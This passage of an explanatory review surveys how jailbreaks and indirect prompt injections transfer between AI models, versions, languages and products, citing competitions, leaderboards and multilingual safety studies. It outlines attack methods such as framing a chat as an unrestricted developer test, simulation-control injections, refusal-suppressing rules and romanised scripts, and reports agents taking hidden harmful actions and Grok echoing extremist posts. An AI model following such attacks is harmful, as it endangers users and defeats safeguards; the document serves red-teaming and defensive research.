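The failure to transfer was even clearer for image attacks on vision-language models. These models accept pictures as well as text, and an attacker can alter a picture's pixels until one of them complies with a harmful request. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) describes an unsuccessful search for altered pictures that would also work on other models. This result was puzzling because text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, and altered pictures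 often transfer between image classifiers.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests that whether an attack on one model also works on another depends on what the attack changes. Some attacks change the input, which every model receives in the same form, while others change a model's internal activations, which differ between models. The paper proves that this difference matters in a simple case, where two networks give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently. Any input that fools one network also fools the other, but a change to the first network's activations does not necessarily have the same effect in the second. The paper also reports attacks on activations that jailbroke the language models they targeted but failed on others.

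A vision-language model takes in a picture through a projector, a component that converts it into the model's internal representation. Each model has its own projector, so altering a picture works much like altering the activations directly, according to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper. As evidence, it found that such attacks can transfer when two models' representations are sufficiently aligned after the projector. It also constructed attacks that work by changing the input rather than the activations, and these transferred to new vision-language models. The failures to transfer in 2024 therefore apply to one way of attacking through pictures and aren't evidence that image attacks in general stay within one model.

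### Transfer in public competitions

Companies increasingly use models as agents that read documents, run code and operate websites. This exposes the models to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. Gray Swan AI, which tests AI security, held public competitions in 2025 and 2026 in which people attacked agents for prize money. The models were anonymous and the tools were simulated.

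*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier competition, in which users could also attack the agent directly. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 60,000 attempts succeeded. The organizers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten, most models broke them in nearly 100% of scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had not been in the competition, so every attack that succeeded against them had transferred from another model.

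Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. One reusable attack template worked in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three Gemini models, and in 33% on each of Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

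| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | (source) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks therefore transfer better from well-defended models to weaker ones than the other way around. An attack that beats a well-defended model is usually strong enough to beat weaker ones, but an attack on a weak model may have worked only because that model was poorly defended. Every other developer in the test had reason to treat a failure in Claude Opus 4.5 as a serious warning, but Anthropic could learn almost nothing about its own model from a failure in Qwen3 VL.

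The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. With only 44 attacks from Claude Opus 4.5, a rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. But many attacks didn't work reliably even on the model they had first worked on, where 50% or more succeeded again for the Claude and GPT models. Some of the apparent failures to transfer are therefore probably due to chance.

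Some methods carried over much better than most individual attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks by one participant that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks presented the task as a simulation that the injected text could control. By contrast, the organizers published 95 attacks on Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. A red team can't tell from a count of successful attacks which kind it has found, but it can find out by rerunning the attacks on a few robust models.

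### When one developer's failure is informative about another's

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research organization that red-teams AI models, ran the same attacks on the leading models of four developers (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It built the attacks from 67 components, such as false claims of authority, invented documents and encodings. Of the more than 100 million possible combinations, it tested 1,000 chosen at random and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

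The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. The last column of the table gives the average cost of finding one by random search. The $14,000 figure comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results.

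| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5, 448 combinations were universal jailbreaks, but none of these was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who assumed that all leading models were about equally weak would have badly misjudged the other two models from Grok's results alone, or Grok from Claude's results alone.

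The two models that resisted the attacks were not necessarily secure. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be more effective against well-defended models. Their automated judge also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample labelled by people, though it wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. Finding no successful jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations is also compatible with a true success rate of about 0.3%, or about 300,000 of the 100 million possible combinations.

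FAR.AI also tested all four models through their developers' own services, where developers usually add filters and other safeguards. Two similar models could therefore get different results because of their filters. Angell and colleagues recommend such filters but ran open-weight models without these safeguards.

Among vulnerable models, failures in one developer's model can still help other developers decide what to test. Some of FAR.AI's components raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in all five domains, while the effect of others depended on the model and the domain. Inexpensive random search also gave a good indication of where expert attacks would succeed. Across the ten combinations of model and domain, the ranking of success rates under random search had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking under expert guidance. The experts mostly made attacks on known weak points more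 effective and did not uncover new kinds of weakness.

A model's general ability does not reliably predict whether it will share another model's failures. In the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a weak and statistically insignificant correlation (−0.31) between how often attacks on a model succeeded and its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Models from the same developer resembled each other more, which suggests that training methods matter more than ability.

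A developer should therefore take a failure in another company's model most seriously when that model resists most attacks or is closely related to the developer's own. A failure in a poorly defended model is mainly a reason to try the same attack on the developer's own model, which usually takes little effort.

### From a model to its fine-tuned descendants

Two companies' models are most closely related when one company fine-tunes the other's open-weight model for its own product. An attacker can then study the open-weight model in detail without access to the product.

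Tan and colleagues tested this with eight parents, all safety-trained chat models. They fine-tuned each parent separately on five datasets, covering general instructions, programming and mathematics, and attacked the descendants with 100 harmful requests. The table compares GCG suffixes optimized on different models and includes a stronger attack the researchers designed. Each figure is an average over a parent's five descendants.

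| Parent | GCG on the descendant itself | GCG on the parent | GCG on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B | New attack on the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 40.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 1.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 19.0% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 9.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 2.8% | 86.2% |
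| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 21.8% | 85.6% |

Suffixes from the parent did better than suffixes from the other two models in six of the eight rows. One exception is Llama 2 7B, which was one of those two models. Even so, GCG suffixes from the parent worked at most about half as often as suffixes optimized on the descendant, except on Baichuan, where they worked slightly more than half as often. Part of the gap may come from how the paper measures transfer. It counts the prompts that work on both parent and descendant as a share of all prompts, including those that never worked on the parent. In the earlier worked example, this measure would give 4% instead of 40%.

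The researchers also tried to predict which prompts would transfer. They trained simple classifiers on the parent's activations, using four descendants to label prompts as transferable or not, and tested the predictions on the fifth. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy reached about 75% in the deeper layers. How good that is depends on the share of prompts that transferred. Only 24.4% of ordinary GCG suffixes from this parent did, and on a set like that, a classifier that always predicted no transfer would be right 75.6% of the time.

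The new attack provides stronger evidence that the classifiers detected something real. It searches for prompts that move the parent's activations in the direction the classifiers associate with transfer. With a GCG-style search, the attack succeeded against 52% to 65% of requests on the five Llama 2 7B descendants, compared with 21% to 27% for GCG itself. The higher figures in the table come from the same attack with a different search method.

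The weakness also remained after most changes that a company might make before release. Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware changed the new attack's success rate by at most six percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 requests. Another round of training on human preferences lowered the rate by 5 to 13 points, but it was still at least 54% for every parent.

A defence that changed the parent before fine-tuning did much better. It rearranges and rescales the parent's internal numbers in a secret way that leaves every answer unchanged, and the company then fine-tunes this altered copy. In tests with four parents, attack success rates fell from 67–89% to 18–31%. Because the alteration doesn't change the parent's answers, the protection must arise during fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to the protected model's internals might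 be able to undo it.

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model should treat a jailbreak of the original model as a probable problem in its own product. Its product may still be vulnerable even if the original resists attack, because GCG, an automated jailbreak method, usually worked better when aimed directly at the fine-tuned model.

### From an old version to a new one

A new version of a model may keep the old one's training data and methods, but its developer has had time to fix known failures. In tests of successive versions, some weaknesses persisted unchanged and others disappeared.

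In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI in May 2026. The model refused every direct harmful request. They then tried a jailbreak published on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak presents the conversation as a developer's test with no restrictions. It worked on 100% of requests without any changes and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes to prepare, each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

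The result shows that DeepSeek hadn't fixed a publicly known failure, and that the model's perfect record on direct requests did not predict it. It also goes against FAR.AI's general expectation that developers will have blocked the exact wording of published jailbreaks, so that only the underlying method carries over. Timm and colleagues rewrote the jailbreaks for the leaderboard for that reason. An evaluator should try both the original wording and new versions, since success with the original is the clearest sign that a developer has done nothing about the failure.

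Weaknesses in how a company lets customers use a model can also last for several generations of models. Researchers had shown that customers could remove GPT-4's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. More than a year later, *Illusory Safety* (2025) reported that the same approach still worked on GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of DeepSeek R1. The team behind the paper had also found that larger, more capable models could be more vulnerable to some of these attacks.

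Other comparisons show improvement. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI's tests found stronger safeguards in GPT-5 than in earlier OpenAI models, such as o3, against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI's findings also led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. The 2026 leaderboard tests found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, or in their successors, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

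A fix can also be limited to one subject. The expert combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Timm and colleagues found about as many or more on Grok 4.5, and random search found more overall. Retesting only the biology failures would have made the new version look much safer.

Comparing two versions of a model is also difficult when some of the attacks were developed on one of them. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. But participants had developed some of those attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. The organizers had selected at most nine attacks per model in each of 41 scenarios, so no more than 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked again, the older model's rate on attacks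 from other models would be about 36%, more than twice the newer model's 16%. The newer model therefore resists these old attacks better, but the comparison doesn't measure how well it would resist people attacking it directly.

Changing a setting can also change how vulnerable a model is, even when the version stays the same. Kimi K2 was vulnerable to 30% of the attacks when it reasoned before answering and to 35% when it did not. A developer who changes the default amount of reasoning has therefore changed the system that the red team tested.

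## From one language to another

Developers do most of their safety training and testing in English, but people use the same models all over the world. Two papers in 2023 showed that safety training often failed in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. According to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into such languages and measured a jailbreak rate of 79% on GPT-4. Deng and colleagues found that models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, according to *Minionese*. They also released MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in ten languages that researchers still use.

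These papers suggested a simple rule, that a model is safest in English and becomes less safe as a language becomes rarer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, still follows it. The table gives its failure rates on harmful requests without a jailbreak in three studies, including one by Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*

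| Study | English | Bengali | Yoruba | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Translational Note* | 0% | 10.7% | About 9% | A small classifier labelled the answer unsafe |
| Atil and colleagues | 6.0% | 54.0% | Not tested | GPT-4o judged the answer unsafe |
| *Minionese* | About 8% (average of five major languages) | Not tested | 100% | The answer was not a refusal |

All three studies found a gap, but its size varied widely, and the studies used different requests, translations and judges. The rule in the last row is especially broad because it counts any answer that isn't a refusal, even a muddled one that helps nobody. *A Translational Note* attributes the drop from 79% to about 9% to two more years of multilingual safety training, but the two figures come from different models and tests, so they can't show how much the training helped.

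### Separating the model, the request and the language

A model can fail because it is weak in every language, because the request is hard to refuse, or because the language itself causes trouble, and a failure rate alone doesn't distinguish these causes. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separates them with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the students are language models, the questions are harmful requests, and a right answer is a safe one.

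The researchers gave the MultiJail requests to 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most models at four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations. From each configuration they sampled ten answers to each request in each language, about 1.9 million in total. GPT-5.2 judged each answer safe or unsafe, and its verdicts matched those of two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of a sample.

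Their equation for the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's general robustness |
| δ | The change in this model's robustness in this language |
| β | The hardness of the request, based on English |
| γ | The difficulty of the language for all models and requests |
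| τ | The extra difficulty of this request in this language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there. Suppose a model has θ = 1.2 and a request has β = 0.2 and α = 2. In English, the probability of a safe answer is σ(2 × (1.2 − 0.2)) = σ(2), or 88%. Suppose that in Swahili the model is a little weaker (δ = −0.3) and the language a little harder (γ = 0.2). The probability falls to σ(2 × (0.9 − 0.4)) = σ(1), or 73%. If this particular request is also harder to recognize as harmful in Swahili (τ = 0.5), the probability falls to σ(0), or 50%.

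The failure rate has risen from 12% to 50%, and more than half of the rise comes from the wording or subject of one request. General safety training in Swahili might not fix that part, and a developer who saw only the final rate wouldn't know about it.

The data can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in that language leaves all predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. They estimated the rest with a method that keeps τ small unless the data are strong evidence against that. The results depend somewhat on such choices. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other reference languages, two lists of the 100 largest gaps typically shared about 55 entries. That overlap is far larger than chance would produce, but small enough to make any single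 value of τ uncertain.

### Models that fail more often in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. GPT models often followed the older pattern, failing most in Swahili or Javanese.

Grok showed the largest reversal, giving unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. In versions that answer without reasoning first, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. The reversal matters little in practice for DeepSeek, whose overall failure rate was only about 3%.

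Changing the randomness setting made little difference to a model's behaviour, so the 61 configurations aren't 61 independent tests. With each model counted once, 6 of 16 were least safe in English. Zhang and colleagues also ran most of the configurations on XSafety, a machine-translated dataset. There, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, the same number as before, but eight Grok configurations left the group and eight GPT configurations joined it. So the reversal isn't limited to MultiJail, although a model can show it on one set of requests and not on another. Nobody has yet explained what causes it.

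The other results for closed models look similar. Atil and colleagues gave GPT-4o plain harmful requests in ten languages, and it gave unsafe answers to between 3% and 8% of them in each language. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on 6.0% of requests in English and 1.5% in Bengali. The rule from 2023 thus describes small open models much better than these closed ones.

It may still hold for closed models in rarer languages, since the smallest languages in both studies have tens of millions of speakers. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Among requests that a model had answered safely in English, average rates of unsafe answers after translation ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. This is direct evidence that safe answers in English don't guarantee safe answers in such languages. But the measure leaves out every request that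 a model answered unsafely in English, so it could not have detected a reversal like Grok's.

Migone's figures are also a poor guide to which model is safest. Nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone calculated the same quantity in three ways from the same responses. The models largely agreed on which language families were riskiest, but some of those were families where translation had produced degenerate text.

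### Incomprehension and mistranslation

Poor language skills explain little of Grok's better record outside English, even though a model that can't read a request won't help with it. Zhang and colleagues had another model check Grok's answers for signs of incomprehension, such as a request for a translation or a reply unrelated to the question, which found them in only 2.2% of the answers. Without those answers, Grok's failure rates were 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and answers from configurations that were least safe in English. The English answers complied in detail, while the matching answers in low-resource languages were short refusals.

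Mistranslation could cause the opposite error. If a translator accidentally makes a harmful request harmless, a model that answers it looks unsafe in that language. Native speakers rated 945 MultiJail requests translated into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, judging 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably flawed. The Bengali translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up, and the Chinese translation turned a question about drugging someone's drink into one about secretly drinking it.

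Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ overall. But among the most extreme values, the native speakers found six severe mistranslations, when about two would be expected by chance. Automated measures of translation quality were also only weakly related to τ overall.

One bad test item can distort a broader conclusion. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons, with theft averaging 4.0 among the 100 largest values of τ. But at least eight of the 18 theft entries are the same hot-wiring request in different languages. Without those eight, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, near the bottom of the harm categories. Weapons remain fairly high at 2.7.

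Some requests may be harder in one language than in another even when the translation is perfect. Native speakers examined 30 such requests with very large gaps between languages and found a cultural mismatch in 12. A request for an American's Social Security number, for example, may not look like an invasion of privacy in a language whose speakers mostly live in countries without such numbers. The sample is too small to show how often this happens.

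### Predicting failures in an untested language

If a model's safety in one language helps predict its safety in another, the equation should predict results in a language that the researchers left out when fitting it. Zhang and colleagues tested this, and also tested leaving out a random fifth of the data or a whole family of models. The table gives the AUROC of their full equation and of the best of five simpler predictors, most of which use average failure rates.

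| Left out | Full equation | Best simpler predictor |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the data | 0.940 | About 0.90 |
| One language | 0.875 | 0.701 |
| One family of models | 0.834 | 0.863 |

Predictions for a new language were less accurate than predictions of missing results in known languages, but still good. Dropping τ made no difference there, because nobody can estimate request-specific gaps without data from that language. The useful information was how robust each model is and how hard each request is. An evaluator who has tested a model thoroughly in nine languages can therefore make a reasonable list of the requests most likely to fail in a tenth.

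The comparison makes the equation look somewhat better than it should, because the simpler predictors didn't include the obvious one for an evaluator to use, a request's average failure rate in the other languages. A good AUROC also doesn't mean that anyone can predict how often a model will fail in a new language, because that rate depends on the unknown values of γ and δ.

The equation treats safety as a single quantity, so a model that refuses to help with theft should also tend to refuse to help with fraud. To check this, the researchers ran a factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden factors that could explain many correlated results. On MultiJail, the strongest factor was 7.4 times as large as the next, well above their minimum ratio of 3. On XSafety, the ratio was 3.3, so the evidence is borderline.

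Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism. A simpler possible explanation is that developers who train thoroughly against one harm probably train thoroughly against others, which would make refusals correlate across models even if each model handled each harm separately.

Their data also show that in low-resource languages, more requests got a safe answer on some tries and an unsafe one on others. A test that tries each request once is therefore more likely to miss a weakness in those languages than in English.

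### Jailbreaks and defences across languages

The safest language for plain requests isn't necessarily the safest under attack. Atil and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on six models. One rewrites the request as a logical formula and tells the model it is working on formal semantics. The other gives the model rules that discourage refusal, such as never starting with "Sorry", and adds a suffix. The second jailbreak's inventors had optimized the version used here for GPT-4o.

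On average across the models, English was the safest of the ten languages for plain requests and the least safe under the logic jailbreak. Telugu was the third least safe for plain requests and the safest under both jailbreaks. Results for individual models, each based on 200 requests, varied widely.

| Model and type of request | English | Chinese | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B, plain | 2.0% | 3.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
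| Qwen 2.5 14B, logic | 59.5% | 60.0% | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, rules and suffix | 99.5% | 92.0% | 83.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 4.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o, logic | 61.0% | 61.5% | 62.0% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o, rules and suffix | 15.0% | 32.5% | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, plain | 6.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, logic | 6.0% | 6.0% | 29.5% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, rules and suffix | 0.0% | 45.0% | 47.5% | 16.0% |

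Qwen goes from much safer in English to much less safe. Atil and colleagues suggest that a model has to know a language well to follow a complicated trick in it. On Llama 3.1 8B in Bengali, the logic jailbreak did worse than plain requests, succeeding 30.5% of the time compared with 54.0%. Some of this apparent safety may just be confusion, because the researchers didn't count invalid answers as unsafe.

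Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite pattern. The prompt with rules and a suffix never worked in English, where the model usually detected the trick, but it worked on nearly half of the requests in Chinese and Swahili. A red team that tried this jailbreak only in English would have found no successful attacks. Testing Qwen in Swahili with plain requests would also have given a red team no reason to suspect that jailbreaks work better in English. Evaluators have to test combinations of language and attack, because results for each alone can mislead them about which combination is most effective.

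The effect of a defence also varied by language. Atil and colleagues added a prompt encouraging the model to check its own answer for safety. On plain requests to Qwen 2.5 7B, the prompt cut the rate of unsafe answers in Swahili from 17.0% to 3.0% but raised it in English from 11.5% to 27.5%. The prompt helped stronger models more reliably. On GPT-4o, it reduced successes of the logic jailbreak by 67% in English and 94% in German.

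They also trained a small filter on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to plain requests. It was good at detecting unsafe answers to jailbreaks absent from its training data, but much worse on other models' answers to plain requests. The languages in which it did best and worst changed with its design. A company can't assume that a filter with good results in English will protect its users in other languages.

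### The refusal direction in other languages

A model's internal activity helps explain why safety training carries over to some languages and not others. According to *Minionese*, Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that the pattern of activations controlling whether a model refuses, called the refusal direction, works across languages. Models therefore don't seem to need a separate refusal mechanism for each one. Jailbreaks can still succeed outside English because the model's activations separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly there.

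In a simplified picture, a model refuses when a request's activations pass a threshold along the refusal direction. In English, most harmful requests lie well past that threshold and most harmless ones well short of it. In a language where the two groups lie closer together, more harmful requests fall short, and the model answers them even though its refusal mechanism is intact.

*Minionese* tested this in three small open models with 385 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one of similar length and structure. The researchers sorted 18 languages into four tiers by amount of training data and trained simple classifiers to use the models' activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For the first three tiers, the classifiers reached an AUROC of at least 0.85. The models often complied with harmful requests in Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, which are in the third tier, so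 the activations evidently contained information about harm that didn't lead to refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, which are in the fourth tier, the classifiers did little better than chance in the later layers.

For Hindi, a developer might therefore only need to repair the link between recognition and refusal, but for Yoruba the model may first need to learn the language better. The classifiers don't prove this, because the model may not use the information that a classifier can find.

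The writing system matters as well as the language. When the researchers spelled requests phonetically in Latin letters, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 99% of those in Korean and 97% of those in Chinese. Its average for ordinary translations into major languages was about 8%. French requests spelled partly in Cyrillic almost never worked. Translating only the harmful words and leaving the rest in English worked moderately well in every tier. Even a thorough test in standard Chinese characters therefore leaves other ways of writing Chinese untested.

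### What translation can't test

Almost all of these results come from requests translated from English. Using the same requests in every language makes the languages easy to compare, but it misses attacks that depend on a language's own writing, slang or culture.

Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026), in *Beyond English and Evasion*, describe a dataset of 1,897 prompts that a native Chinese speaker wrote from scratch. Some replace a sensitive character with one that sounds or looks similar, and some split a character into its parts. Others use Pinyin (Chinese in Latin letters), emoji or drug-trade slang. Translating English prompts would not produce most of these. The prompts cover self-harm and violence, drugs, fraud, and political satire, and human annotators have labelled 1,544 of them with the right kind of response.

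The researchers have not yet tested any models on the dataset, so it shows what English-based tests omit but not how much the omission matters. It is also a limited measure of good judgment, because all 501 drug prompts call for a refusal and a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on them. Only 113 prompts in the whole dataset call for an ordinary helpful answer.

Writing prompts natively in each language also makes comparison harder. A prompt built on a Chinese pun has no exact English equivalent, so a failure on it can't show whether the model is less safe in Chinese than in English. Zhang and colleagues note that no existing dataset is both natively written and fully comparable across languages. An evaluator can use translated prompts to compare languages and native prompts to look for local weaknesses.

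Local law can change the right answer even when the wording is accurate. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a government test in which Canadian annotators judged Cantonese answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use were invalid in that setting.

### Joint tests by government institutes

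An international network of government AI institutes ran that test in February 2025, as the second of three, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Singapore's institute led it, with partners from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, using over 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Native speakers checked the translations, and people at the participating institutes judged the models' answers.

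Vij and colleagues report that, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, without saying which model was which. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10% to 15% of the English results. An answer had to be relevant as well as safe to count as acceptable, so part of the gap may reflect the models' weaker skills in those languages.

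The gap depended on the type of harm. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks, where only about half of the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one model. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other. In Cantonese, which the institutes tested only on privacy and intellectual property, answers that were acceptable in English but not in Cantonese were about as common as the reverse, so the two languages had about equal failure rates even though some of the failures were different.

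The institutes also compared human verdicts with those of an automated judge. The verdicts differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, often because an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. These differences are as large as the gap between languages, so relying on the automated judge alone could have created or hidden such a gap.

The participating countries did not all have the same influence over the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that Kenya's team annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. The Kiswahili results therefore show how models handle a shared set of translated prompts, which may not cover the harms that matter most in Kenya.

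*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's next test, which examined agents that use tools. Two models attempted 156 tasks, some malicious and others harmless but risky, in each of nine languages. Across languages, pass rates ranged from about 33% to 57% for the first model and 14% to 35% for the second. English had a small overall advantage, which came entirely from the first model, and no language was consistently safer across types of risk.

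A pass rate of 40% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so small differences between languages mean little. A low pass rate also doesn't always indicate danger, since an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or using a tool incorrectly. Translation made failures unrelated to safety more likely, because a translator might change a name in the task but not in the code of the tool that had to look it up, which would make the lookup fail.

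## From a bare model to the product built on it

Evaluators often test a language model through its API (application programming interface), which lets software send the model text and receive its answers. Such a test examines only the bare model, not the product built on it. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, therefore distinguish the model from the product, and the product from the wider system that includes its users and surroundings. A model that is harmless on its own can become hazardous once it has access to a browser or a payment system, even if that tool is also safe on its own.

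### A request's path through a product

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's assistant to compare the hotels on a web page and book the cheapest one. The request may first reach an input filter, often a small model that looks for dangerous requests. The filter can block a dangerous request that the bare model would have answered, but it can also create a new kind of failure by blocking a harmless request.

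Some filters change which model answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affects harmless requests. The product can therefore have the weaknesses of both models. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) says that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 was on the fallback model. If so, a red team that tested only Fable 5.1 would have missed those attacks.

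The product also adds its system prompt to the request. Anthropic measures this effect in its system cards, which report its tests of new models. In these tests, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, than through the API without a system prompt. Claude Mythos 5.1 also improved. An earlier model, Mythos 5, had weaknesses in child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with them by changing the claude.ai system prompt and left changes in training for later models. A product that another company builds on Mythos 5 doesn't automatically get that prompt, so it may still have the weaknesses.

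The scaffold determines what the model sees on each call. One call might ask it to extract the hotel prices, a second to summarize the reviews, and a third to choose a hotel. Splitting the task can mean that no single call reveals a harmful purpose, or that a call omits a warning the model needed. A scaffold can also prevent failures, for example by using another call to check an earlier answer.

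Tools let the model act on its answers. If the bare model follows a malicious instruction, it produces bad text, but the travel assistant might pay a fraudulent hotel. Tools also expose the model to indirect prompt injection. Anthropic points out that every web page, advertisement and embedded document a browser agent reads could carry such an attack, and that an attacker could exploit many of the agent's abilities, such as filling in forms and downloading files.

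Finally, an output filter may check the answer before the customer sees it. The filter can block a harmful answer, but if it reads only the final answer, it can't stop a payment the agent has already made.

### The Grok failure of July 2025

The wrapper around a model can create a failure, as happened with Grok in July 2025. An update added outdated instructions that told the bot to match the tone and context of the posts it was answering, so in threads with extremist posts, it repeated and reinforced their views. xAI, the company that develops Grok, said in its public apology that the cause was a change to code upstream of the bot and was independent of the underlying language model.

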